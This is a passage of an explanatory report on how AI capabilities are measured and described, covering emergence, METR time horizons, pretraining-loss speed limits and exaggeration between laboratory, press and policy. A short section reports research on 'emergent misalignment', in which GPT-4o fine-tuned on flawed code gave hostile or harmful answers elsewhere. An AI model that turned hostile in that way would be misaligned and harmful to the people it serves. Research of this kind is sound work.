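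Krakauer and colleagues ask for more. In their view, a system has an emergent property only if a simpler, higher-level description can predict its behaviour without the details underneath. Engineers can predict how water flows from quantities such as pressure and total mass, without tracking each molecule. The technical name for replacing many details with a few such quantities is coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

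- scaling, where adding components produces a new organisation that has a simpler description
- criticality, meaning a rapid change such as a phase transition that also leads to a new organisation
- compression, where the system itself uses a shorter internal representation
- novel bases, meaning a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities
- generalisation, where abilities gained on one task help with different ones

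A jump in a benchmark score is not enough to show emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a program that works only once its last piece is added. Its performance jumps at that point, but nobody would call the result emergent. They also distinguish "knowledge-out" emergence, in which simple parts produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" emergence, in which a system absorbs structure from a complex environment. Emergence in language models would be of the second kind, because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing. If much of an ability was already present in that writing, the case for calling it emergent is weaker.

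Their most suggestive example is OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. A later study suggested that this representation was closer to a large collection of separate rules of thumb than to one compact model, so Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence incomplete. Berti and colleagues adopt a similar standard and report that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested against it.

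This definition is useful for explaining how models work, but it is a poor guide to what they can do. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a pocket calculator is very capable but has no emergent properties in their sense. A model could likewise be dangerous without meeting any of the five conditions.

### Google's Bengali claim

In April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* told millions of viewers about "emergent properties", which the correspondent Scott Pelley described as skills that AI systems were unexpectedly teaching themselves. According to the transcript in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, his example was a Google program that had adapted on its own to the language of Bangladesh, "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, added that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali".

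The program was PaLM, which Google had trained on Bengali. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed to a paper by Google researchers that put Bengali at 0.026% of the training data. That is about 200 million of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. He said PaLM had learned to complete sentences in many languages, but Google had not trained it to translate or to answer questions. "It learned these emergent capabilities on its own," he said. This reply defends the claim only if "emergent" means unintended, but viewers had heard that the program learned a language it had never seen.

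Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had made a more specific claim a year earlier, saying that PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". That was false too. In May 2023, a month after the broadcast, *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023) reported a search of PaLM's training data for sentences that appeared alongside their translations. Two of the paper's three authors worked at Google. The search found more than 30 million such pairs across 44 languages, with at least thousands for every language studied, including Bengali.

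They also trained smaller models without the translation pairs they had found, to test how much those pairs mattered. In models with 1 billion parameters, translation into English from widely used languages got much worse, falling by 7.4 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. With 8 billion parameters, the loss was about two to three points in several conditions. Larger models seem to depend less on accidental examples, which gives Google's reply some support. PaLM may well have learned much of its Bengali translation from separate texts in the two languages, which would be impressive without any exaggeration.

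CBS made one clarification, telling The Daily Beast that the clip had shown PaLM, not Google's chatbot Bard. In May 2024 the online transcript still said that the program had not been trained to know Bengali.

### Senator Murphy and chemistry

A few weeks before the broadcast, US Senator Chris Murphy posted on Twitter that "ChatGPT taught itself to do advanced chemistry". He wrote that nobody had programmed it to learn the subject and that it "decided to teach itself", and warned, "We aren't ready." AI researchers objected at once. Gizmodo reported that Timnit Gebru, another former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, asked him not to spread misinformation.

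Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper with Krakauer, told Murphy that every sentence of his statement was incorrect. In *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* (2023), she explains that ChatGPT does not decide to learn anything and that its training data included a lot of chemistry. Murphy answered that he had been using "shorthand" and accused his critics of trying to bully policymakers away from regulation. Mitchell found the accusation strange, since many of the critics wanted tougher transparency rules for AI companies.

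Her criticism of the main claim was right, but "every sentence" was an overstatement. Nobody had written rules of chemistry into ChatGPT, and it did answer anyone who asked. Murphy could have written that OpenAI had trained a model on a huge amount of text, including a lot about chemistry, and that it could now answer chemistry questions nobody had specifically prepared it for. That would have been accurate and still a reason for concern, and it would have kept the responsibility with OpenAI instead of shifting it to the software, as "decided to teach itself" did. The linguist Emily Bender made the same complaint about the Bengali story, telling BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties "makes it harder to create appropriate regulation".

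### Which sense a policy argument needs

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, to step back from a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". One argument for such a pause is that a slightly larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning. This argument holds only if the ability is both abrupt and unpredicted, and if warning signs are missing from every reasonable measure, not just exact match. The mirage paper weakens the argument considerably, because several of the standard examples did have warning signs. The results on loss thresholds and random seeds still give it some support, but they do not show how often a dangerous ability would emerge this way.

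*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, makes a more careful argument. It names three difficulties in regulating the most advanced models, the first being that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly. It therefore proposes that developers assess risks before releasing a model and keep monitoring it afterwards. This argument holds even if models improve smoothly, as long as developers cannot reliably predict what a model will be able to do.

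That argument still largely holds. A smooth curve helps only if somebody has thought of the dangerous task, built a test for it and measured smaller models finely enough. Many dangerous tasks also fail if a single step goes wrong, so small forecasting errors matter a great deal. And an ability can go unnoticed in a finished model. When Briakou and colleagues wrote the names of languages in the prompt in those languages ("Français" instead of "French"), PaLM's translations out of English improved by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. The model had not changed; earlier testers had underestimated it. The objection does suggest adding to the proposal that developers should test smaller models with continuous measures before training the next one.

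The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, states that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and lists this among the technical obstacles to managing risk. This statement also uses "emerge" in the unpredicted sense, and the word "sometimes" makes it easy to defend, since PaLM's success on Word in Context would be enough to support it. But officials can't learn from it how often forecasts fail or by how much, and they would need to know both to decide how much testing to require.

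The Bengali and chemistry stories are about unintended abilities, so the mirage paper's argument about smooth curves does not apply to them. Unintended abilities are often predictable from the training data, as both stories show, so the stories best support a policy of requiring developers to disclose what they trained on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains to lawmakers that the complexity-science sense of "emergent" is different from the sudden and unpredictable sense, and that the second sense matters to them because a model might unexpectedly gain a risky ability such as autonomous hacking. Wei and colleagues add that some risks grow with scale whether or not they count as emergent, so a danger that increases slowly and visibly may deserve just as much attention.

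### "Emergent misalignment"

Since 2025, researchers have also used "emergent misalignment" for a problem that has little to do with model size. Betley and colleagues introduced the term after they further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Berti and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which narrow extra training, or a small amount of bad data, leads to misbehaviour across many unrelated tasks.

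"Emergent" here means that narrow training produced broad misbehaviour that nobody had trained into the model. Researchers observe the effect by comparing a model before and after the extra training, so it does not require a larger model or a sudden jump on a curve. A reader who knows only the 2022 definition could easily take the phrase to mean that models turn against people once they reach a certain size, which the experiment did not test.

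## Time horizons and the speed of progress

Forecasts and proposals to slow AI development depend more on how fast models are improving overall than on the disputed question of whether particular abilities emerge suddenly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the most quoted measure of this overall improvement, the time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI system can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%.

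### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. Software marks the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
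3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a hypothetical model has a horizon of two hours and a *k* of 1, its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

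| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The model's 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. The gap can be larger for real models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes that METR's first estimates for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

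A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is also an average, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### What a time horizon doesn't mean

In January 2026 Kwa wrote a note for METR on how people misread the measure. He first explained that a time horizon refers to the hours a person would need for a task, not how long an AI can work on its own. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than a person would, and a system that runs unattended for 30 hours doesn't necessarily have a 30-hour horizon. METR also requires a task to be one connected piece of work, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not count as a thousand-hour task.

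Another misreading is that people can hand a model any task shorter than its horizon. Kwa points out that some jobs are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time. The imaginary model above reaches 98% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes or less, and real data would not justify extending the curve that far. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

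The number also applies only to certain kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with a measured horizon of about two hours on software. Even within software, METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, because the contractors had never seen the projects before.

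Doubling the time horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. A system that needs half as many human interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. Very long horizons are even harder to interpret because most projects that last months involve other people, while METR's tasks do not. A "three-year horizon" could mean working for three years with regular feedback from a manager or doing the whole job alone.

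### How saturation widened the error

METR calculates its error ranges by repeatedly resampling its tasks and refitting the curve. This method locates the 50% point well if the model solves many tasks and fails many others. As models began to solve nearly all the tasks, the result came to depend on a few hard ones.

| Model and estimate | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
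| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, January 2026 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 | 3 |
| GPT-5, January 2026 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20.4 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14.5 hours | 6 to 98 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed in January because METR had enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those 31 lengths came from timing people who completed the task, and the rest were estimates. Three weeks later, the new suite was also too easy to measure Opus 4.6 precisely, and the model's interval ran from less than a working day to more than two working weeks. METR's *Progress Report*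 (2026) describes the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The last two rows differ because METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that restrains the shape of a fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the lower figure of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 but says she does not take it literally.

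METR also tested other reasonable ways of fitting the data. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* concludes that these generally kept the results within the published intervals, and that the choice of tasks matters most. The January estimates support the second conclusion. With the new task suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

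### Critics of the trend

Kwa accepts that the horizon of any one model is imprecise, but defends the trend. Horizons range from seconds for GPT-2 to hours for recent models, so whether GPT-2's true horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly changes the slope. METR also fitted several curves to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects a curve that levels off because it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

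Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the graph "cannot be saved". METR recruited its contractors mainly through its staff's professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. When METR tested tasks from its own software, engineers who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. Witkin also estimates that about a third of the main task set has public solutions that models may have memorised. In the 2025 paper, no model had a success rate above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, which Witkin considers closer to real work.

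These are good reasons not to say that a model "does five hours of human work". They are weaker objections to the trend, provided the human times are wrong by a similar factor at every task length. Suppose the measured horizon grew from one minute to five hours. If every human time was five times too long, the real growth was from 12 seconds to one hour, which is still 300-fold, so the doubling time is unchanged. But if only the times for the five-hour tasks were five times too long, the real growth was 60-fold, or 5.9 doublings instead of 8.2, and a doubling time of seven months becomes nearly ten. Witkin suspects the second kind of error, because specialists might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones.

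*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested part of this objection by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. Witkin had expected that uncertainty to be enormous, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, and the intervals for individual models widened by 14%. Including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so METR's method may have underestimated the length of some tasks as well as overestimating others. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger contractors had taken the harder tasks, and such a pattern could change the doubling time. Kwa also acknowledges that errors in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

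The evidence for short-term changes in speed is weaker than the evidence for long-run growth. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and METR's data included only 14 tasks in that range. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could improve its result by training on similar tasks, even unintentionally.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the trend with companies' own figures. Extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found on its internal research tasks, and 41 times longer than Google's. The gap shows that a forecast can be far off when it applies a horizon from tidy benchmark tasks to real research. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the extrapolations combined METR's results with a capability index.

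### "Twice as good" every seven months

In February 2026, shortly after METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6, Sky News reported on the graph, telling readers that according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months (carried by Coast FM as *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, 2026). The doubling was in the length of software task at which models succeed half the time.

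Doubling a model's time horizon is very different from doubling its success rate. If the imaginary model's horizon doubles from two hours to four, its success rate rises from 80% to 89% on 30-minute tasks, from 50% to 67% on two-hour tasks, and from 20% to 33% on eight-hour tasks.

Later in the same report, Sky News explains the 50% rule correctly and quotes METR's Joel Becker as "increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". But it then errs in the other direction by adding that progress "could just as easily be slowing down". A wide interval around one model's estimate does not make a slowdown as likely as a speed-up. METR's data pointed to a speed-up, and Becker told Sky News that progress seemed to be accelerating.

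MIT Technology Review had already called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI" that month, in an article that METR recommended for its nuance. METR's own wording contributed to the confusion. As Witkin notes, its announcement described the measure as the length of tasks that AI agents "can complete", without mentioning the 50% success rate or software. *The latest AI scaling graph* had similarly objected that social media posts about METR's paper made claims about tasks in general, which the paper itself did not.

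The claim that time horizons double "every seven months" also depends on the starting date. With METR's January 2026 estimates, the doubling time is 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023, and 89 days if it starts in 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. *METR Time Horizons* estimated the recent rate at about 10 times a year, compared with about three times before 2024, and forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

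The comparison between METR's two task suites is easy to misstate. METR wrote that progress since 2023 was "20% more rapid" when measured with the new suite, because the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. That is about 21% shorter, which makes progress about 26% faster.

### Judgment tasks and combined indices

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes a new index, MCI, alongside time horizons. It also adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report.

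Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where software can check the answer. Progress on METR's older tasks may therefore overstate progress on work such as choosing a research direction.

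An index combines many benchmarks into a single score to avoid relying on one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, scores Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with an interval of about 152 to 158. The points are useful for comparing models, but unlike hours, they have no meaning outside the index.

The two measures also show different amounts of acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI describes the results as consistent, and both do show faster progress, but the difference matters for any policy that depends on the size of the speed-up.

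### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a different measure of progress, based on pretraining loss, and proposed using it to control the pace of development. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error when predicting text that developers kept out of training. It is usually expressed as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Log-perplexity is 0.69 if *p* is always 50% and 0.51 if *p* is always 60%.

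*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. All the test data came from OpenAI's own codebase, so part of the change may reflect better training on code. The faster fall in log-perplexity also does not imply that the models were becoming more capable seven times as fast.

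Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. For this purpose, loss has the advantages of changing smoothly and saturating more slowly than a benchmark. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, considers that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

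In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Models with equal loss can therefore have very different abilities. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, shows this with figures from Kaplan's article, using scores from Anthropic's own capability index.

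| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Under a limit on loss alone, the models in each group would have counted as almost equally capable. The index may exaggerate the differences, since benchmarks tend to use tasks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning helps most. But a limit meant to prevent dangerous abilities must still cover gains of this kind.

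Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could change the figure by adjusting their training or the test format. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A developer could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model would give Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, and it would meet any limit. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

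The third drawback is that developers who could not lower their loss might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, progress could jump.

Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would gain time and give companies a standard they could improve. Kaplan instead proposes tracking several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This should be harder to game than a single limit, though developers would still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others.

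### Twice as fast on which scale?

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that claims about speed need an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount of change. Celsius is such a scale for temperature, but AI capability has none. The same progress can therefore be a straight line on one reasonable scale and a curve on another.

Suppose a model's 50% horizon starts at one hour and doubles every six months, and *k* is again 1. The table shows this progress in hours, in doublings and in success rate on eight-hour tasks.

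| Months | 50% horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings | Success on 8-hour tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | – | 11% | – |
| 6 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 20% | 9 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 33% | 13 |
| 18 | 8 hours | 4 | 1 | 50% | 17 |
| 24 | 16 hours | 8 | 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 30 | 32 hours | 16 | 1 | 80% | 13 |
| 36 | 64 hours | 32 | 1 | 89% | 9 |

AI progress keeps accelerating when time horizons are measured in hours, but it is steady when they are measured in doublings. When progress is measured by the success rate on eight-hour tasks, it speeds up and then slows down. Depending on the measure, a writer could truthfully describe the last year as explosive growth, business as usual or a plateau.

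Loss has a similar problem because nobody knows how low it can go. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, so the loss has a floor above zero. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 removes a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.5, but half of it if the floor is 0.7. Pachocki lists the unknown floor and the problem of comparing companies among the difficulties with the proposal. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan compares only the slopes of their curves. Even the slopes must be compared carefully, since a more predictable set of code leaves less room for improvement.

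The choice of scale already affects a safety commitment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when overall capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In autumn 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

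Suppose a model's horizon rises from two hours to four in six months, then from four hours to 16 in the next six. The second gain is twice the first when measured in doublings, six times in hours, and two and a half times in success on eight-hour tasks. If the horizon had risen only to 10 hours, progress in the second period would have been three times as fast in hours but only about 1.3 times as fast in doublings. The company would then have crossed the threshold if it measured progress in hours, but not if it used doublings.

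Measured acceleration also depends on the comparison period. METR estimated that Anthropic's index was rising 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Epoch AI's 90% acceleration came near the start of that baseline period. If both figures applied to the same index, progress would now be about 3.6 times as fast as before April 2024. A policy that uses "twice as fast" as a trigger, or a law that limits the growth of capabilities, therefore needs to name the index, its scale and the baseline period in advance.

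Some questions about pace can be answered knowing only how models rank in capability and when they were released. If a developer releases a model that matches one a rival released six months earlier, the developer was six months behind, whatever scale is used to measure capability. But the six-month lag doesn't show how much more capable the rival's model was during that time.

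## How wording changes between laboratory, press and policy

A developer may report in a system card that its model completed half of a set of software tasks, with certain tools and a certain number of attempts. Even if no one lies, the result may have become a claim that AI can do a programmer's job by the time officials hear about it.

One cause is that some words have two meanings. AI researchers often use "reasoning" for the text a model writes before its answer, but most people take it to mean thinking. Writers also leave out caveats, as Sky News did when it described the trend in METR's time horizons as AI "getting twice as good".

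Developers can also choose which tests to report. Suppose two equally good models are tested on the same 20 benchmarks, and each scores higher on ten by luck. If each developer publishes only the ten its own model won, both announcements will be accurate, but each will show that developer's model winning every reported test.

A claim about AI can sound more authoritative when it refers to something people already trust. Passing the bar exam sounds impressive because the exam is used to license lawyers, but it was not designed to test software.

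### Strategic polysemy and "glosslighting"

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, examine how double meanings work in AI. Their argument has five steps:

1. Most words have several related senses, and people usually work out the right one from context. This is innocent polysemy, and every natural language has it.
2. Polysemy becomes strategic when a speaker gains from having more than one sense in play. This can be harmless, as in a pun.
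3. Many AI terms, such as "agent", "hallucination" and "alignment", have a narrow technical sense and a broader one that often suggests a human mind.
4. Specialists hear the narrow sense, while investors, journalists and officials hear the broad one. The speaker benefits from the broad sense and can retreat to the narrow one if challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting".
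5. Because the misunderstanding is foreseeable, people who keep using such terms are responsible for it even if they don't intend to deceive anyone. Scare quotes and footnotes do not excuse them.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" popularised a method in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The paper leaves open whether the model is "actually 'reasoning'", but the title omits this caveat, so people who read only the title see an unqualified claim that the method elicits reasoning.

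LaCroix and colleagues are inconsistent about intent. They first write that strategic polysemy occurs when a speaker intends to communicate distinct senses, but later they include speakers who sincerely mean only one. Such speakers may be careless, but "strategic" suggests a plan, and "glosslighting" suggests manipulation. The paper's vocabulary therefore has a mild technical sense and a more accusing ordinary one. They explain in a footnote that gaslighting need not be deliberate, but they consider this kind of disclaimer inadequate when AI researchers use it.

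Every science reuses ordinary words. In physics, for example, holding a heavy box still for an hour does no "work" on it, and nobody considers that usage deceptive. LaCroix and colleagues accept that this reuse is normal and that AI differs from other fields only in scale and speed. But they point out that the everyday meanings of "fitness" and "competition" in evolutionary biology influenced how the public received Darwin's ideas, with terrible social consequences. They add that glosslighting exploits a word's ordinary and technical meanings at the same time.

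This reply shows that reusing words can do harm, but not which AI terms do. Researchers could test this by describing the same system to one group of readers in the usual terms and to another in literal terms, then comparing how well each group predicts what the system can do. They could also record what speakers say when challenged. When Google defended its Bengali claim, for example, it retreated to using "emergent" to mean unintended. It also matters whether the speaker gains from the confusion, as a company might if investors overestimate its product. LaCroix and colleagues support their case with quotations and headlines, which show that the double meanings exist but not how many people they mislead.

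Literal replacements can also be wrong. In an appendix, LaCroix and colleagues translate "hallucination" as "output divergence from training distribution", but they explain earlier that a model that invents a citation is producing a sequence that is likely under that distribution. They translate "emergence" as "nonlinear scaling phenomena", which fits sudden jumps but not abilities that are merely unintended.

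### Evaluations described as standards

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) discuss borrowed authority in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. Following the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, they define a standard as an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts and usually approved by a recognised professional body. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, has strict voting procedures, rules for balanced representation and policies for handling opposing views. Most standards are voluntary, so they depend on people accepting the process as legitimate.

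In other fields, the standard normally comes before the test. A bicycle helmet standard sets the impact a helmet must withstand, and a laboratory then checks whether a particular helmet meets it. In AI, people often build the evaluation first and use it in place of an agreed standard. A developer may design the test, choose the pass mark and announce the result, as Anthropic did with its virus trials.

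Abdu and Jacobs call this confusion the "standards metaphor". They argue that it gives AI companies unearned authority over questions such as child safety and election misinformation, which need other kinds of expertise and public debate. The metaphor also appears in government. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work centres on evaluations.

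Some of their evidence is weaker. They interpret Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an argument for delaying regulation. But in the passage they quote, he says AI testing is "in its infancy" compared with the testing of aircraft and cars, and asks for money to improve it. That is close to their own view that evaluations are not yet standards.

They also write that slippery language is a marketing feature of AI evaluations, citing *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). But that study was about how people use benchmarks at work, and it did not examine marketing. Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States, eight in research, eight in product work and three in policy. Their answers suggest that many professionals are not easily impressed by scores. All 19 used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as proof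 of what a model could do. A low score was more likely to stop a model's release than a high score was to secure it. One software developer had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark.

Researchers relied more on benchmarks. One said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. A policy researcher said that policy requires knowing what a model can do in absolute terms, which comparisons between models do not show. The three people in policy were two research scientists and a senior manager, so the study offers little evidence of how legislators read scores.

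Abdu and Jacobs do not think making evaluations more like standards would be enough, because industry has also captured standards bodies. They want policymakers to agree on goals before anyone builds the tests, and to make sure the process represents the public interest.

### What health research shows about press releases

The best measurements of how claims become exaggerated on their way to the public come from medicine. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the article by giving more direct advice, turning a correlation into a cause, or applying animal research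 to people.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from the same universities in 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Period | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Cause | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
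| Cause | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The pattern held up for causal claims and animal research but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues think their definition of exaggerated advice may be the reason. If a study linked chocolate to better health and the press office added a warning not to eat too much, the warning would count as an exaggeration.

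In Sumner and colleagues' study of press releases from 2011, 81% of news stories exaggerated causal claims when the press release had done so, compared with 18% when it had not. News was therefore about 4.5 times as likely to exaggerate when the press release did. The study reported an odds ratio of 20, which compares odds of about 4.3 to 1 with odds of about 0.22 to 1 and is easy to misread as "20 times as likely".

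The 2011 figures imply that about 71% of the news stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a press release that had already exaggerated, so journalists didn't introduce most of the exaggeration. The studies are observational, so they can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Something in the original research article might have misled both the press office and the reporter.

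Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more news coverage. In 2011, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −9 to 22 percentage points, so a substantial benefit is possible. Bratton and colleagues found almost no difference for causal claims, but they cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage.

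These findings may not fully apply to AI. A university press office promotes research that reviewers outside the university have checked. An AI developer usually writes both the system card and the announcement, and it sells the product. Its incentive to exaggerate is probably stronger than a press office's, and comparing the two documents would not reveal any exaggeration already in the system card.

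### What researchers have measured for AI

Studies of AI and computer science have measured how wording differs between research papers and the news. The evidence on how developers' announcements affect news and policy consists mostly of examples, expert opinion and inference from medicine.

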